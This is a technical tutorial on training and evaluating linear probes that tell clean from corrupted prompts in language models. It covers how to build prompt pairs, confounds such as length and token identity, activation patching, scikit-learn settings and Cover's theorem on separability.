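# Linear probes for telling clean from corrupted inputs: training, cross-validation and random-dimension baselines

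## What a clean-versus-corrupted probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to find out whether that activity predicts some property of the input. In the clean-versus-corrupted design, the probe tests whether a language model's activity predicts that a prompt has been altered. The researcher runs the model on intact ("clean") prompts and altered ("corrupted") versions of them, records part of what the model computes, and trains a logistic regression to sort the recordings into the two kinds. The result is an accuracy score, such as 90%. Such probes are common in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts. They take little compute because they need only ordinary runs of the model and a small classifier. Interpreting the score takes more care, and requires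 understanding how the model processes a prompt.

### A prompt pair inside the model

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, an early and much-dissected language model. The natural next word is "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Now change one word:

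- clean prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- corrupted prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to"

In the corrupted prompt no name repeats, so nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John as the person who gets the drink. The two prompts make one pair.

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word and the comma count as one token, both prompts have fourteen tokens and differ only at the tenth. The model turns each token into a vector and revises that vector at each layer. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers and there are twelve layers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an activation as the vector at a given layer and token position.

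Each layer adds to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running vector after layer $\ell$, called the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token position separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, which move information between positions. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

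In the Mary and John pair, the two runs are identical at tokens one to nine, so no probe could tell them apart there. At token ten they differ from the outset because the token itself differs. The last token, "to", starts from the same vector in both runs, so any difference there must have arrived through attention. Wang and colleagues traced the route for GPT-2 small. Some heads attend from the second "John" back to the first and mark the repetition, which the corrupted prompt lacks. Others carry that mark to the end of the sentence, and a last group copies out the remaining name.

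### Activation patching, and how a probe differs from it

Researchers mostly build pairs of clean and corrupted inputs for activation patching, in which they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used an early version in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They adapted mediation analysis from statistics, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may cause headaches that lead a patient to take aspirin, which also affects the outcome. Their treatment was an edit to a prompt. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure how much of this change passed through one neuron,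 they kept the original prompt, set the neuron to the value it would have had under the edit, and measured the ratio again.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay out the usual procedure as three runs. The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores its activations, runs the corrupted prompt and records the output, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one stored clean activation put in place of its own. For Mary and John, a suitable measure of the output is the logit difference $LD$: the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The effect of the patch is then

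$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch changed nothing and 1 if it brought back the clean result in full.

Patching changes an activation while the model runs, so any resulting change in output is evidence about what that activation does. A probe only reads a copy of the activation and leaves the output unchanged. Vig and colleagues gave this difference as a reason for preferring interventions. Probing finds a correlation between activations and a property, but an activation may hold information "by coincidence", without the model using it.

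Activation patching and probing can detect only what the model does differently on the two prompts in a pair. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the parts of a model that deal with Merkel as opposed to Biden. It will miss any part that deals with political leaders in general, because that part does the same thing in both runs. A probe on the same prompts will miss it for the same reason.

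A probe also needs a difference that all the pairs share. Patching doesn't, because it compares two runs within a single pair, so any swap that changes the answer will do. In the two-names task, Zhang and Nanda replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They recommend swaps of this sort because the corrupted prompt is still a normal sentence. In their data, corrupted prompts have the same distribution as a fresh draw of clean ones. The label "corrupted" then depends only on how the researcher made the prompt, and no classifier can be expected to beat chance on new examples. Swapping in a third name does create a shared difference, since clean prompts repeat a name and corrupted ones don't. The probe then picks up name repetition or something that goes along with it. If the new name is always "Alice", the probe is quite possibly just detecting "Alice".

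### The probe and its scores

Linear probes in their present form go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points, and kept the measurements from altering the network.

For the clean-versus-corrupted task the probe is a logistic regression. Given an activation $x$, it computes

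$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each dimension of $x$ and $b$ is a constant. The output $p$ lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the estimated probability that the prompt was corrupted. Training sets $w$ and $b$; the language model stays frozen.

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly, usually with "corrupted" as the label whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Suppose three clean prompts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three corrupted ones score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The probe labels four of the six correctly, so accuracy is 0.67. The corrupted prompt scores higher in eight of the nine clean-corrupted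 pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. If every score were half as large, the probe would label everything clean and accuracy would fall to 0.5, but AUROC would stay at 0.89 because the order of the scores would be the same.

Chance level is the expected score of a classifier with no information. It is always 0.5 for AUROC, but for accuracy it is 0.5 only when clean and corrupted prompts are equally common. If each clean prompt has three corrupted versions, a classifier that always predicts "corrupted" is right 75% of the time.

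A transformer (the architecture of GPT-2 and nearly all current language models) is nonlinear, but parts of it read the residual stream through linear maps, as Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. One of these maps is in the final step, which turns a vector into scores for the next token. A linear probe can pick out any information that such a map can, which is a reason to use a linear classifier. Their theorem assumes that the model reads the feature linearly, so it doesn't identify which features the model reads this way.

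In their experiment, they trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. The output stage reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20% in runs where the model had learned a certain kind of solution (uniform guessing would get about 1%). The activations contained the answer, but mostly in a form that the linear probe could not decode. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

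### A running example

A hypothetical experiment with invented numbers will serve as a running example. A researcher writes 400 pairs like the one about Mary and John and runs a model on all 800 prompts. From each run she stores one activation of width 768, taken at the last token and always from the same layer. Half of the activations are clean and half are corrupted, so chance is 0.5 for both accuracy and AUROC.

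For some reason she suspects 64 of the 768 dimensions in particular. These make up her candidate activation slice, the part of the activations that she gives to the probe. (The sizes match GPT-2 small, where 768 dimensions shared among twelve heads come to 64 per head.)

She scores the slice by 5-fold cross-validation. She divides the 400 pairs into five groups of 80, trains a probe on four groups (640 activations), tests it on the fifth (160 activations), and repeats this until each group has been the test group once. Within each test group, AUROC is based on 80 × 80 = 6,400 comparisons between a corrupted example and a clean one.

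### Three questions, one score

Suppose a researcher's probe on 64 dimensions scores well above 0.5. She might take this as evidence that the difference between clean and corrupted prompts can be read at this place in the model, that it is concentrated in these 64 dimensions, or that the model uses it. These are separate claims, and each needs its own comparison.

A probe is designed to test whether the difference between clean and corrupted inputs is decodable, meaning that this kind of probe can predict it from these activations. The difference is decodable if the probe scores clearly above chance on pairs not used in training.

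That is a modest finding because, as Alain and Bengio explain, a layer can transform what it receives but cannot add information about the input. Everything that separates a clean prompt from its corrupted version is already in the text, so the score shows only that some of it has reached this activation in a form that a linear classifier can use. They illustrate the importance of form with a photograph of a lion, shown once as an image and once as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the image.

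Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged prompts by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their spelling or inserting irrelevant sentences. They then trained probes on five language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters to tell damaged prompts from clean ones. AUROC was about 0.96 to 1.00 from the earliest layers on. Such high scores are hardly surprising with damage that heavy, and they do little to show that any one layer is special.

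If the difference between clean and corrupted inputs is spread over the whole vector, a probe on nearly any 64 dimensions might score well. To tell whether the difference is concentrated in her slice, the researcher therefore has to compare it with random slices of the same size, called a random-dimension baseline. It also helps to know how well a probe on all 768 dimensions can do. If her slice ties with the random ones, its 64 dimensions could still contain the difference, but a probe on them does no better than a probe on a typical slice.

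Barez and colleagues note that no operation in a transformer singles out individual coordinates of the residual stream, whereas inside an MLP a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. A set of 64 residual stream coordinates is therefore a fairly arbitrary unit, and a difference between clean and corrupted inputs could lie along a single direction that involves all 768.

A high probe score doesn't show whether the model uses the difference between clean and corrupted inputs. Garg and Beck's models recovered the right answer from some damaged prompts and not from others, although probes could almost always detect the damage. When they trained probes to predict failure instead, using only the output of the first layer, AUROC averaged 0.78. Some of that may reflect how badly a prompt was damaged, since the figure pools light and heavy corruption and, as they warn, a probe can raise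 its score by detecting severity alone. Because a probe only reads activations, even one that predicts failure can't show that the model uses the difference. To test that, the researcher has to change the activation, by patching or some other causal test, and compare the model's output with its output when the activation is unchanged.

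## Making the prompt pairs and choosing which activations to read

A logistic regression can use any difference between the two sets of prompts to separate them, including differences the researcher didn't intend. If she deletes a word, the prompt becomes shorter as well as damaged, and a probe that detects length can score as well as one that detects damage. Before training, she has to decide how to corrupt the prompts without changing much else, and which of the model's activations to read.

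### What each kind of corruption changes

Garg and Beck corrupted prompts in four ways. One of their prompts comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and contains the sentence "Which skin surface will produce the most heat?" The four middle rows of the table show that sentence after Garg and Beck corrupted half of the question. The table also includes a token swap and embedding noise for comparison.

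| Corruption | Result | Length and later positions | Token frequency | Distance from normal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token swap | "... produce the most light?" | Same, if both words are one token | Same, if both words come from one pool | Small |
| Word deletion | "skin will the?" | Shorter, and later tokens move up | Depends on which words go | Large |
| Function-word replacement | "and an and will produce an but of?" | Shorter where a lost word had several tokens | Shifts to the commonest words | Large |
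| Misspelling | "Wihch sikn surface wlil produce the most haet?" | Roughly the same | Shifts to rare word pieces | Moderate |
| Inserted distractors | "Dolphins jump water. Monkeys climb. Which skin surface ..." | Longer | Shifts to the distractors' words | Each sentence is nearly normal, the sequence is odd |
| Noise on embeddings | The text stays the same | Same | No real token at the noised positions | Outside anything in training |

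A token swap changes the least, provided that the researcher chooses the words carefully. In the running example, she can draw three names, A, B and C, for each pair from one pool of (say) 100 single-token names. The clean prompt uses A, B and then B again, and the corrupted prompt uses A, B and then C. Every name is then equally likely to appear at the tenth token in either kind of prompt, so a name like "Alice" doesn't predict the label, and the two sets differ only in whether a name repeats.

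Deleting a one-token word from a fourteen-token prompt shifts every later token back one position, so the last token moves from position fourteen to thirteen. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. If all the clean prompts have fourteen tokens, a probe can therefore tell clean from corrupted prompts by the last token's position, even before the first layer runs. Llama and Qwen models introduce position inside the attention calculation instead, which delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Varying the length of the clean prompts so that the two sets overlap in length helps.

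If words are replaced with "the", "of" or "and", a probe can do well just by detecting an excess of function words. Replacement can also change the token count, because a long word may take several tokens and its replacement only one. Garg and Beck list replacement among the modes that alter the token count, but in their patching analysis, which needs aligned tokens, they treat it as length-preserving and drop the examples where the lengths differ.

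Garg and Beck made misspellings by shuffling the inner letters of words longer than three letters. Tokenizers usually have a single token for a common word and build unusual strings from pieces, so "haet" gets different and rarer tokens than "heat", and a probe could learn to detect those tokens. A probe could also learn to recognize the distractors, which they took from a fixed pool of 100 short statements such as "Fish swim." A researcher can test for that by keeping some distractors out of the training data.

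Another way to corrupt an input is to add random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, which produces no corrupted text. Zhang and Nanda take this method from Meng and colleagues (2022). The noise is about three times the usual spread of the embeddings. The input's length and token positions stay the same, but the noised vectors don't correspond to any word.

Zhang and Nanda found that activation patching gives different results depending on whether prompts are corrupted with noise or by swapping words. They corrupted prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in" either with noise or by swapping in "The Colosseum", then restored the clean activations of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swaps. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with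 noise. On the two-names task in GPT-2 small, noise and swaps also identified different sets of attention heads. One head in the first layer normally attends from the repeated name back to its first occurrence. With noise, this behaviour largely disappeared, and two of the three measures of patching effect wrongly marked the head as harmful.

They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never meets on real text, but they call their evidence tentative. On some arithmetic tasks, though, swaps gave a sharper peak than noise. All of this concerns patching, but the same worry applies to probes. A probe trained on noised runs may detect that the model is in a strange state rather than how it handles a missing name.

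Logistic regression also has a peculiarity with noise. Suppose the noise has mean zero and the two classes are equally large. The gradient of the training loss with respect to $w$, at the point where $w$ and $b$ are both zero, is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation of a class. At the noised embedding itself the two averages are equal, so this gradient is zero. The gradient for $b$ is zero as well, and because the loss is convex, no other setting does better. The probe's best answer is $p = 0.5$ for every example, however large the noise. Later layers are nonlinear and can turn the extra spread into a shift of the average, which the probe can then detect.

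Garg and Beck have a small experiment that shows how much the kind of corruption matters to a probe. They trained a ten-layer model, with attention but no MLPs, on number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52. They then replaced some of the numbers with zeros, with a number from outside the sequence's range, or with one from inside it. Probes for corruption at the last position scored as follows (AUROC):

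| Replacement | After the first layer | After the seventh layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.978 | 0.970 |
| Out-of-range number | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| In-range number | 0.599 | 0.839 |

The zero is the same token in every corrupted sequence, so a probe can detect corruption from a trace of that token alone. An in-range number is out of place only relative to its neighbours, so a probe can detect it well only after the model has combined information from several positions. Garg and Beck used a single in-range value per sequence, which had the side effect of repeating that number many times in heavily corrupted sequences.

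### Severity as a confounder

Garg and Beck used five pretrained models in the main part of their study: Gemma-3-1B, OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B. Besides the science questions, they used commonsense and reading-comprehension questions, with up to 500 examples per task. They set the corruption rate, the share of the text's tokens they damaged, at six levels from 10% to 100%. They left the answer choices and the instructions at the end intact, so a corrupted prompt had the same correct answer and the same ending as its clean version. Their probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the last token.

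The probes detected corrupted inputs almost perfectly from the earliest layers. On the science questions, the score averaged over the four kinds of corruption was between 0.952 and 0.969 after the first layer, depending on the model. It peaked at 0.987 for the smallest model and at 0.997 or 0.998 for the rest.

The first layer's output was enough to detect corrupted prompts almost perfectly, but predicting whether the model would fail on them was much harder. AUROC for predicting failure from that output was between 0.749 and 0.797 for the five models. When Garg and Beck flagged the 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk, they caught 16% to 33% of all failures, compared with the 10% that random flagging would catch.

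Even that weaker signal may be mostly severity, since these scores pool all the corruption rates. An invented case shows how far severity alone can go. Suppose a model fails on 20% of lightly damaged prompts and 80% of heavily damaged ones, and there are equally many of each. Heavy damage then accounts for 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes. A probe that detects only whether damage is light or heavy has an AUROC of

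$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80$$

where the first term covers a heavily damaged failure against a lightly damaged success, and the second counts ties as half. This probe scores 0.80 without any information about why one prompt fails and another, equally damaged, succeeds. Among prompts with the same damage it scores 0.5.

Garg and Beck therefore also trained and tested probes within a single corruption rate. In the small number model, they used the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between the corrupted activation and its clean counterpart to predict recovery. At a fixed rate this gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95, which differences in rate can't explain. Severity still varies somewhat at a fixed rate, because some tokens matter more than others. Deleting half of a question may or may not remove the crucial word.

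The severity of the corruption mainly affects how easily a probe can tell clean prompts from corrupted ones. A score pooled over corruption rates from 10% to 100% can be high even if the probe misses most of the lightly corrupted prompts, so it is better to report each rate separately. The running example doesn't have this problem because every corrupted prompt differs from its clean version by one name.

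### The corrupted token, the last token or an average

At the corrupted token, a probe can succeed without the model doing anything. In GPT-2 the vector that enters the first layer at position $i$ is $E(t_i) + P_i$, the embedding of the token plus the vector for the position. In the Mary and John pair the two vectors at the tenth token are

$$E(\text{John}) + P_{10} \quad\text{and}\quad E(\text{Alice}) + P_{10}.$$

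If the probe's weights point along $E(\text{Alice}) - E(\text{John})$, the corrupted prompt gets the higher score, and a suitable $b$ separates the two. Using many names doesn't help if clean and corrupted prompts draw them from different lists. In 768 dimensions a linear classifier can generally fit any labelling of up to 769 distinct vectors, so it can memorize which list each of 100 names belongs to. Reading activations from later layers doesn't solve the problem, because the original embedding often remains readable in the residual stream.

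If both classes draw from one shared pool of names, the embeddings at the tenth token have the same distribution in both classes, and the expected score is 0.5. If the score rises after the first layer, attention must have brought in information about the earlier names, as the first-layer head in Zhang and Nanda's experiment does. With a shared pool, the corrupted token is therefore quite an informative position to read.

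The largest token-level result so far comes from *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026), which compared two diffusion language models (LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B) with two ordinary models of similar size (LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). Diffusion language models start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over many steps. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran added noise to maths and trivia prompts by transposing letters, deleting words or substituting look-alike characters such as a Cyrillic "a". Logistic regressions on 100 prompts per condition separated clean from corrupted activations with an accuracy of 0.938 to 0.986 and an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Diffusion models and ordinary models scored almost the same.

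Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models encode the damage, and that their errors on noisy prompts are more consistent with a failure in producing the answer. They describe the probe as correlational. The scores may be weaker evidence than that conclusion needs, because a misspelt word or a Cyrillic letter produces tokens that are rare in clean text, and a probe on those tokens could succeed from their identity alone. It's also not entirely clear what was labelled, because the method section describes classifying tokens and the results section describes classifying inputs. This matters for deletion, since a deleted word leaves no token to label. Each reported score is also the best test result among 17 layers, which biases it upwards.

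The last token avoids the identity problem if both prompts in a pair end in the same token at the same position. Their activations before the first layer are then identical, so the probe gives both prompts the same score. If the test set keeps pairs whole, the two classes have the same set of scores and AUROC is exactly 0.5. Accuracy is also exactly 0.5, because the probe labels one prompt in each pair correctly and the other incorrectly. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports 0.500 at this point for all five of its models, followed by a jump of about 0.4 after the first layer.

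(Layer numbers can mislead here. "Layer 0" means the embeddings for Goel and colleagues and the output of the first layer for Garg and Beck, so 0.500 in one and 0.96 in the other are compatible.)

A jump after the first layer shows that attention has carried information about the corruption to the last token. It doesn't show that the model has recognized anything as wrong. Take a head that spreads its attention evenly over all fourteen tokens. Leaving out rescaling, its output at the last token differs between the two prompts by

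$$\tfrac{1}{14}\, W \left(E(\text{Alice}) - E(\text{John})\right)$$

where $W$ is the matrix that the head applies to what it reads. This is the same difference in names as at the tenth token, only smaller and in another direction, and a probe may well detect it. With a shared pool of names, these differences average out across pairs, and much of an early jump should disappear. A rise in later layers would then fit the route that Wang and colleagues traced for the repeated name.

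An average of the activations over all tokens includes the corrupted token, so it no longer starts out identical for the two prompts. It differs even at the embeddings, where Goel and colleagues got about 0.91 with averages. Averaging still suits a detector that has to catch corruption anywhere in a prompt, when nobody needs to know how the information reached the activations.

In a model like GPT-2, a probe on tokens before the corruption should score exactly 0.5 at every layer, and any other result points to a bug. This check doesn't work for diffusion models because every position can attend to every other.

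### Layer, component and dimensions

A probe that scores well on the residual stream after layer eight may be using information that layer two added, and the score doesn't show which layer added it. To find out what a layer contributes, the researcher can read its output before the model adds it to the stream. Garg and Beck recorded both the stream and the layer outputs in their small model.

She can also read a single attention head. In GPT-2 small, each head produces 64 numbers per token, which an output matrix projects into the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Before this projection, the 64 numbers form a natural slice because they all come from one head. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) read heads this way in *HalluTracer* to predict whether a statement is true or whether a model's answer will be true. They trained a probe on every head's output at the last token of the prompt and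 kept the head in each layer that did best on the training data.

MLP neurons are a third option, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them per layer. Choosing a few neurons is less arbitrary than choosing a few coordinates of the residual stream.

The 64 dimensions in the running example are easiest to defend if they are the output of one attention head and the 768 are the concatenated outputs of all twelve heads. If the 64 are coordinates of the residual stream, the researcher needs another reason to group them. In either case, the reason for choosing them should come from evidence other than the probe scores, such as patching on a different set of prompts.

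No single layer suits every model. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, the signal peaked in the middle-to-late layers of LLaDA, but in Dream it peaked early and had collapsed by the last layer, so always using the last layer would have missed it. A researcher can fix one layer in advance, show the scores for all layers, or average the probes' outputs over layers, as Guo and colleagues did. In their work, averaging beat using a single layer chosen on training data, and learning a separate weight for each layer improved AUROC over the plain average by at most 0.72 percentage points. They studied truthfulness, so their results only suggest that averaging may also work for corruption. An average over layers also can't support a claim about any one layer.

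### A default, and when to depart from it

For a question like the one in the running example, a sensible default is a one-token swap with all names from a shared pool, and one corrupted prompt per clean prompt. The researcher checks that the two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens and end in the same token. She then reads the residual stream at the last token, at the embeddings and after every layer. A probe on the embeddings must score exactly 0.5. She chooses the layer for her main claim before she sees any scores, and also reports the scores for the others. If she has a particular head in mind, she reads that head's output before projection. Training a classifier on the text alone is also worthwhile, in case the clean and corrupted prompts still differ in some way she overlooked.

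A study of real typing or scanning errors has to use those errors, even if they also change other things about the prompt. The researcher can still keep the end of the prompt intact, make the lengths of clean and corrupted prompts overlap, and score each corruption rate separately. If no suitable replacement word exists, adding noise to the embeddings may be the only option, but she should repeat at least part of the experiment with word swaps. To find where the model first represents a repeated name, she should read activations at the corrupted token as well as the last one.

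"Clean" and "corrupted" are poor labels when the corruption lies in what the prompt as a whole implies. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four models worked examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14", from which a model has to infer that "?" means plus. They then replaced one example with one that follows a different rule, such as "7 ? 2 = 5". Each line looks normal by itself, but across this task and a similar one with invented words, a single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58.

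A probe for corruption here could be detecting disagreement between the examples, or just the presence of subtraction. Jiao and colleagues instead trained a separate probe for each operator to predict whether any example in the prompt followed it, using 300 prompts with the operator and 300 without. They split the 300 positive prompts evenly between one, two, three and four examples of the operator, in shuffled order, so that the probe couldn't rely on the number of examples or their position. On prompts with one wrong example, the probes for the right rule and the wrong rule both rose above their baseline, most clearly in the early and middle layers.

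## Fitting the logistic regression

Fitting a probe the size of the one in the running example takes a few lines of code and about a second. The settings still need care, because a logistic regression with more dimensions than training examples can fit any labels, even random ones. How closely it fits them depends mostly on the strength of the penalty on the weights.

### The loss and its penalty

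Call the training activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The label $y_i$ is 1 if $x_i$ comes from a corrupted prompt and 0 if it comes from a clean one, and $p_i$ is the probe's output for $x_i$. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \frac{1}{2Cn}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum is the log loss. A corrupted example adds $-\log p_i$ to it, which is about 0.11 if the probe outputs 0.9, 0.69 if it outputs 0.5 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The last term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the sum of the squared weights, $\lVert w\rVert^2$, and doesn't apply to $b$. A smaller $C$ makes the penalty stronger.

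This is the default objective of *LogisticRegression* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. Version 1.10, still in development, replaces $C$ with alpha, which equals $1/C$.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, which gives

$$w = C\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)\,x_i$$

The weight vector is a sum of the training activations, each multiplied by the probe's error on that example. Activations from corrupted examples are added, and those from clean examples are subtracted. Examples that the probe labels correctly with high confidence contribute little.

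### From stored activations to a fitted probe

Language models often run in 16-bit arithmetic. In *Detection Without Correction*, for example, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) loaded all seven of their models in 16-bit before training probes to detect false answers. The usual 16-bit format can't hold numbers above about 65,500, so even squaring 300 overflows. The researcher should therefore convert her activations to 32-bit numbers (float32) before she computes anything from them. Since scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), the solver described below keeps float32 data in float32, whereas earlier versions converted it to float64. All 800 activations take only 5 MB in float64, so she can switch to it if she has trouble with a fit.

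Next she standardises each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. She computes both from the training activations only and applies the same numbers to the test activations. Without this step, the penalty would be heavier on dimensions that vary less. If one dimension has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another of 10, the probe needs a weight of 10 on the first and 0.1 on the second to move $w \cdot x$ by 1 per standard deviation, so the squared weights differ by a factor of 10,000. The drawback is that standardising inflates dimensions that barely vary and may contain little except rounding error.

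She then chooses $C$ by cross-validation inside the training data. The best value can vary a lot. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained probes on activations from a version of GPT-4o to detect things like harassment and wrong answers. A $C$ of 0.001 worked best on raw activations, and 0.1 worked best on 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses each activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. These values aren't directly comparable, because the features had a different scale and Tillman and Mossing used a different penalty for them (on the absolute weights). If every activation were ten times as large, for example, a $C$ of 0.001 would have the effect that 0.1 has now.

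L-BFGS, the default solver in scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, can minimise the loss. It estimates the curvature of the loss from its last few steps to choose the next one, without storing the full matrix of second derivatives. With the penalty, the loss has a single minimum, so the starting point and random seed don't matter. By default, the current release of scikit-learn sets $C$ to 1 and stops at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ or after 100 iterations. If the solver reaches the iteration limit, the probe hasn't converged, and its weights are usually smaller than they should be, as if the penalty were stronger. That could distort a comparison if some slices need more iterations than others.

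```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

# dims: the column numbers of the slice, e.g. 64 out of 768
A_train = X_train[:, dims].astype(np.float32)
A_test = X_test[:, dims].astype(np.float32)

probe = make_pipeline(
    StandardScaler(),
    LogisticRegression(C=0.01, solver="lbfgs", tol=1e-4, max_iter=5000),
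)
probe.fit(A_train, y_train)

clf = probe[-1]
assert clf.n_iter_[0] < clf.max_iter, "not converged"

scores = probe.decision_function(A_test)   # w.x + b for each test activation
```

The value 0.01 is a placeholder for the $C$ that she chose. The scaler is part of the pipeline, so it computes its means and standard deviations from the training activations alone. The last line returns $w \cdot x + b$ instead of $p$. Both should give the same AUROC, but $p$ can round to exactly 0 or 1 and create false ties.

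Before fitting the classifier, Roy and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept enough of them to cover 95% of the variance. This left 97 to 184 dimensions. The reduction makes the fit easier, but it chooses directions without using the labels. Swapping one name may change the last token's activation only slightly, and the difference could lie in the discarded 5% of the variance.

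### Cover's theorem and training accuracy

A probe's accuracy on its own training data can be perfect even if the labels are random. How easily this happens depends on the number of examples and dimensions, as Thomas Cover showed in 1965. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, which means roughly that no unlucky alignments occur, such as three points on one line in a plane. There are $2^N$ ways to label them clean or corrupted. The number of labellings that a flat boundary (a hyperplane) can separate perfectly is

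$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

If $N$ is at most $d+1$, this count equals $2^N$, so a hyperplane can separate the points under every labelling. At $N = 2(d+1)$, it is exactly half of $2^N$. For four points in a plane, the formula gives $2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings are those in which opposite corners share a label and the two pairs have different labels.

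Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out a proof that adds one point at a time, for hyperplanes through the origin. Write $S(N, D)$ for the number of separable labellings of $N$ points in $D$ dimensions. When a new point arrives, each separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the larger set. It extends to two if some separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, because a small tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $S(N, D-1)$ such cases, and

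$$S(N+1, D) = S(N, D) + S(N, D-1)$$

A probe also has a constant $b$, which is equivalent to adding a dimension in which every activation is 1. Setting $D = d+1$ gives the formula above.

In the running example, each probe trains on 640 activations. With all 768 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate up to 769 points under any labels, so a probe with a weak enough penalty would reach 100% training accuracy even with random labels. The exception is identical activations, such as those at the last token before the first layer, which no classifier can separate.

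With 64 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate a fraction of about $5 \times 10^{-104}$ of the possible labellings, so perfect separation of random labels is practically impossible. Training accuracy is still biased upward. For a least-squares classifier, a standard approximation gives a training accuracy of about 63% on random labels, although the true accuracy on new data is 50%.

These figures cover all labellings, but the researcher's labels always mark exactly one prompt in each pair as corrupted. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020), in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data*, note that Cover's theorem has proved hard to extend to structured data, but a bound is easy to derive here. A hyperplane that separates the classes must score the corrupted prompt above the clean one in all 320 training pairs. Applying the theorem to the 320 differences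 shows that the probability of separating the classes is at most about $5 \times 10^{-29}$ in 64 dimensions.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) trained logistic regressions on activations from Llama 2-7B-Chat to separate answers that match a behaviour, such as preferring immediate rewards, from answers that don't. Each behaviour had 250 pairs, or 500 activations in 4,096 dimensions, and Braun defines the measures of separation on those same training activations. By the theorem, logistic regression could separate these activations under any labels, so clear separation along its direction doesn't show that the direction would separate new examples.

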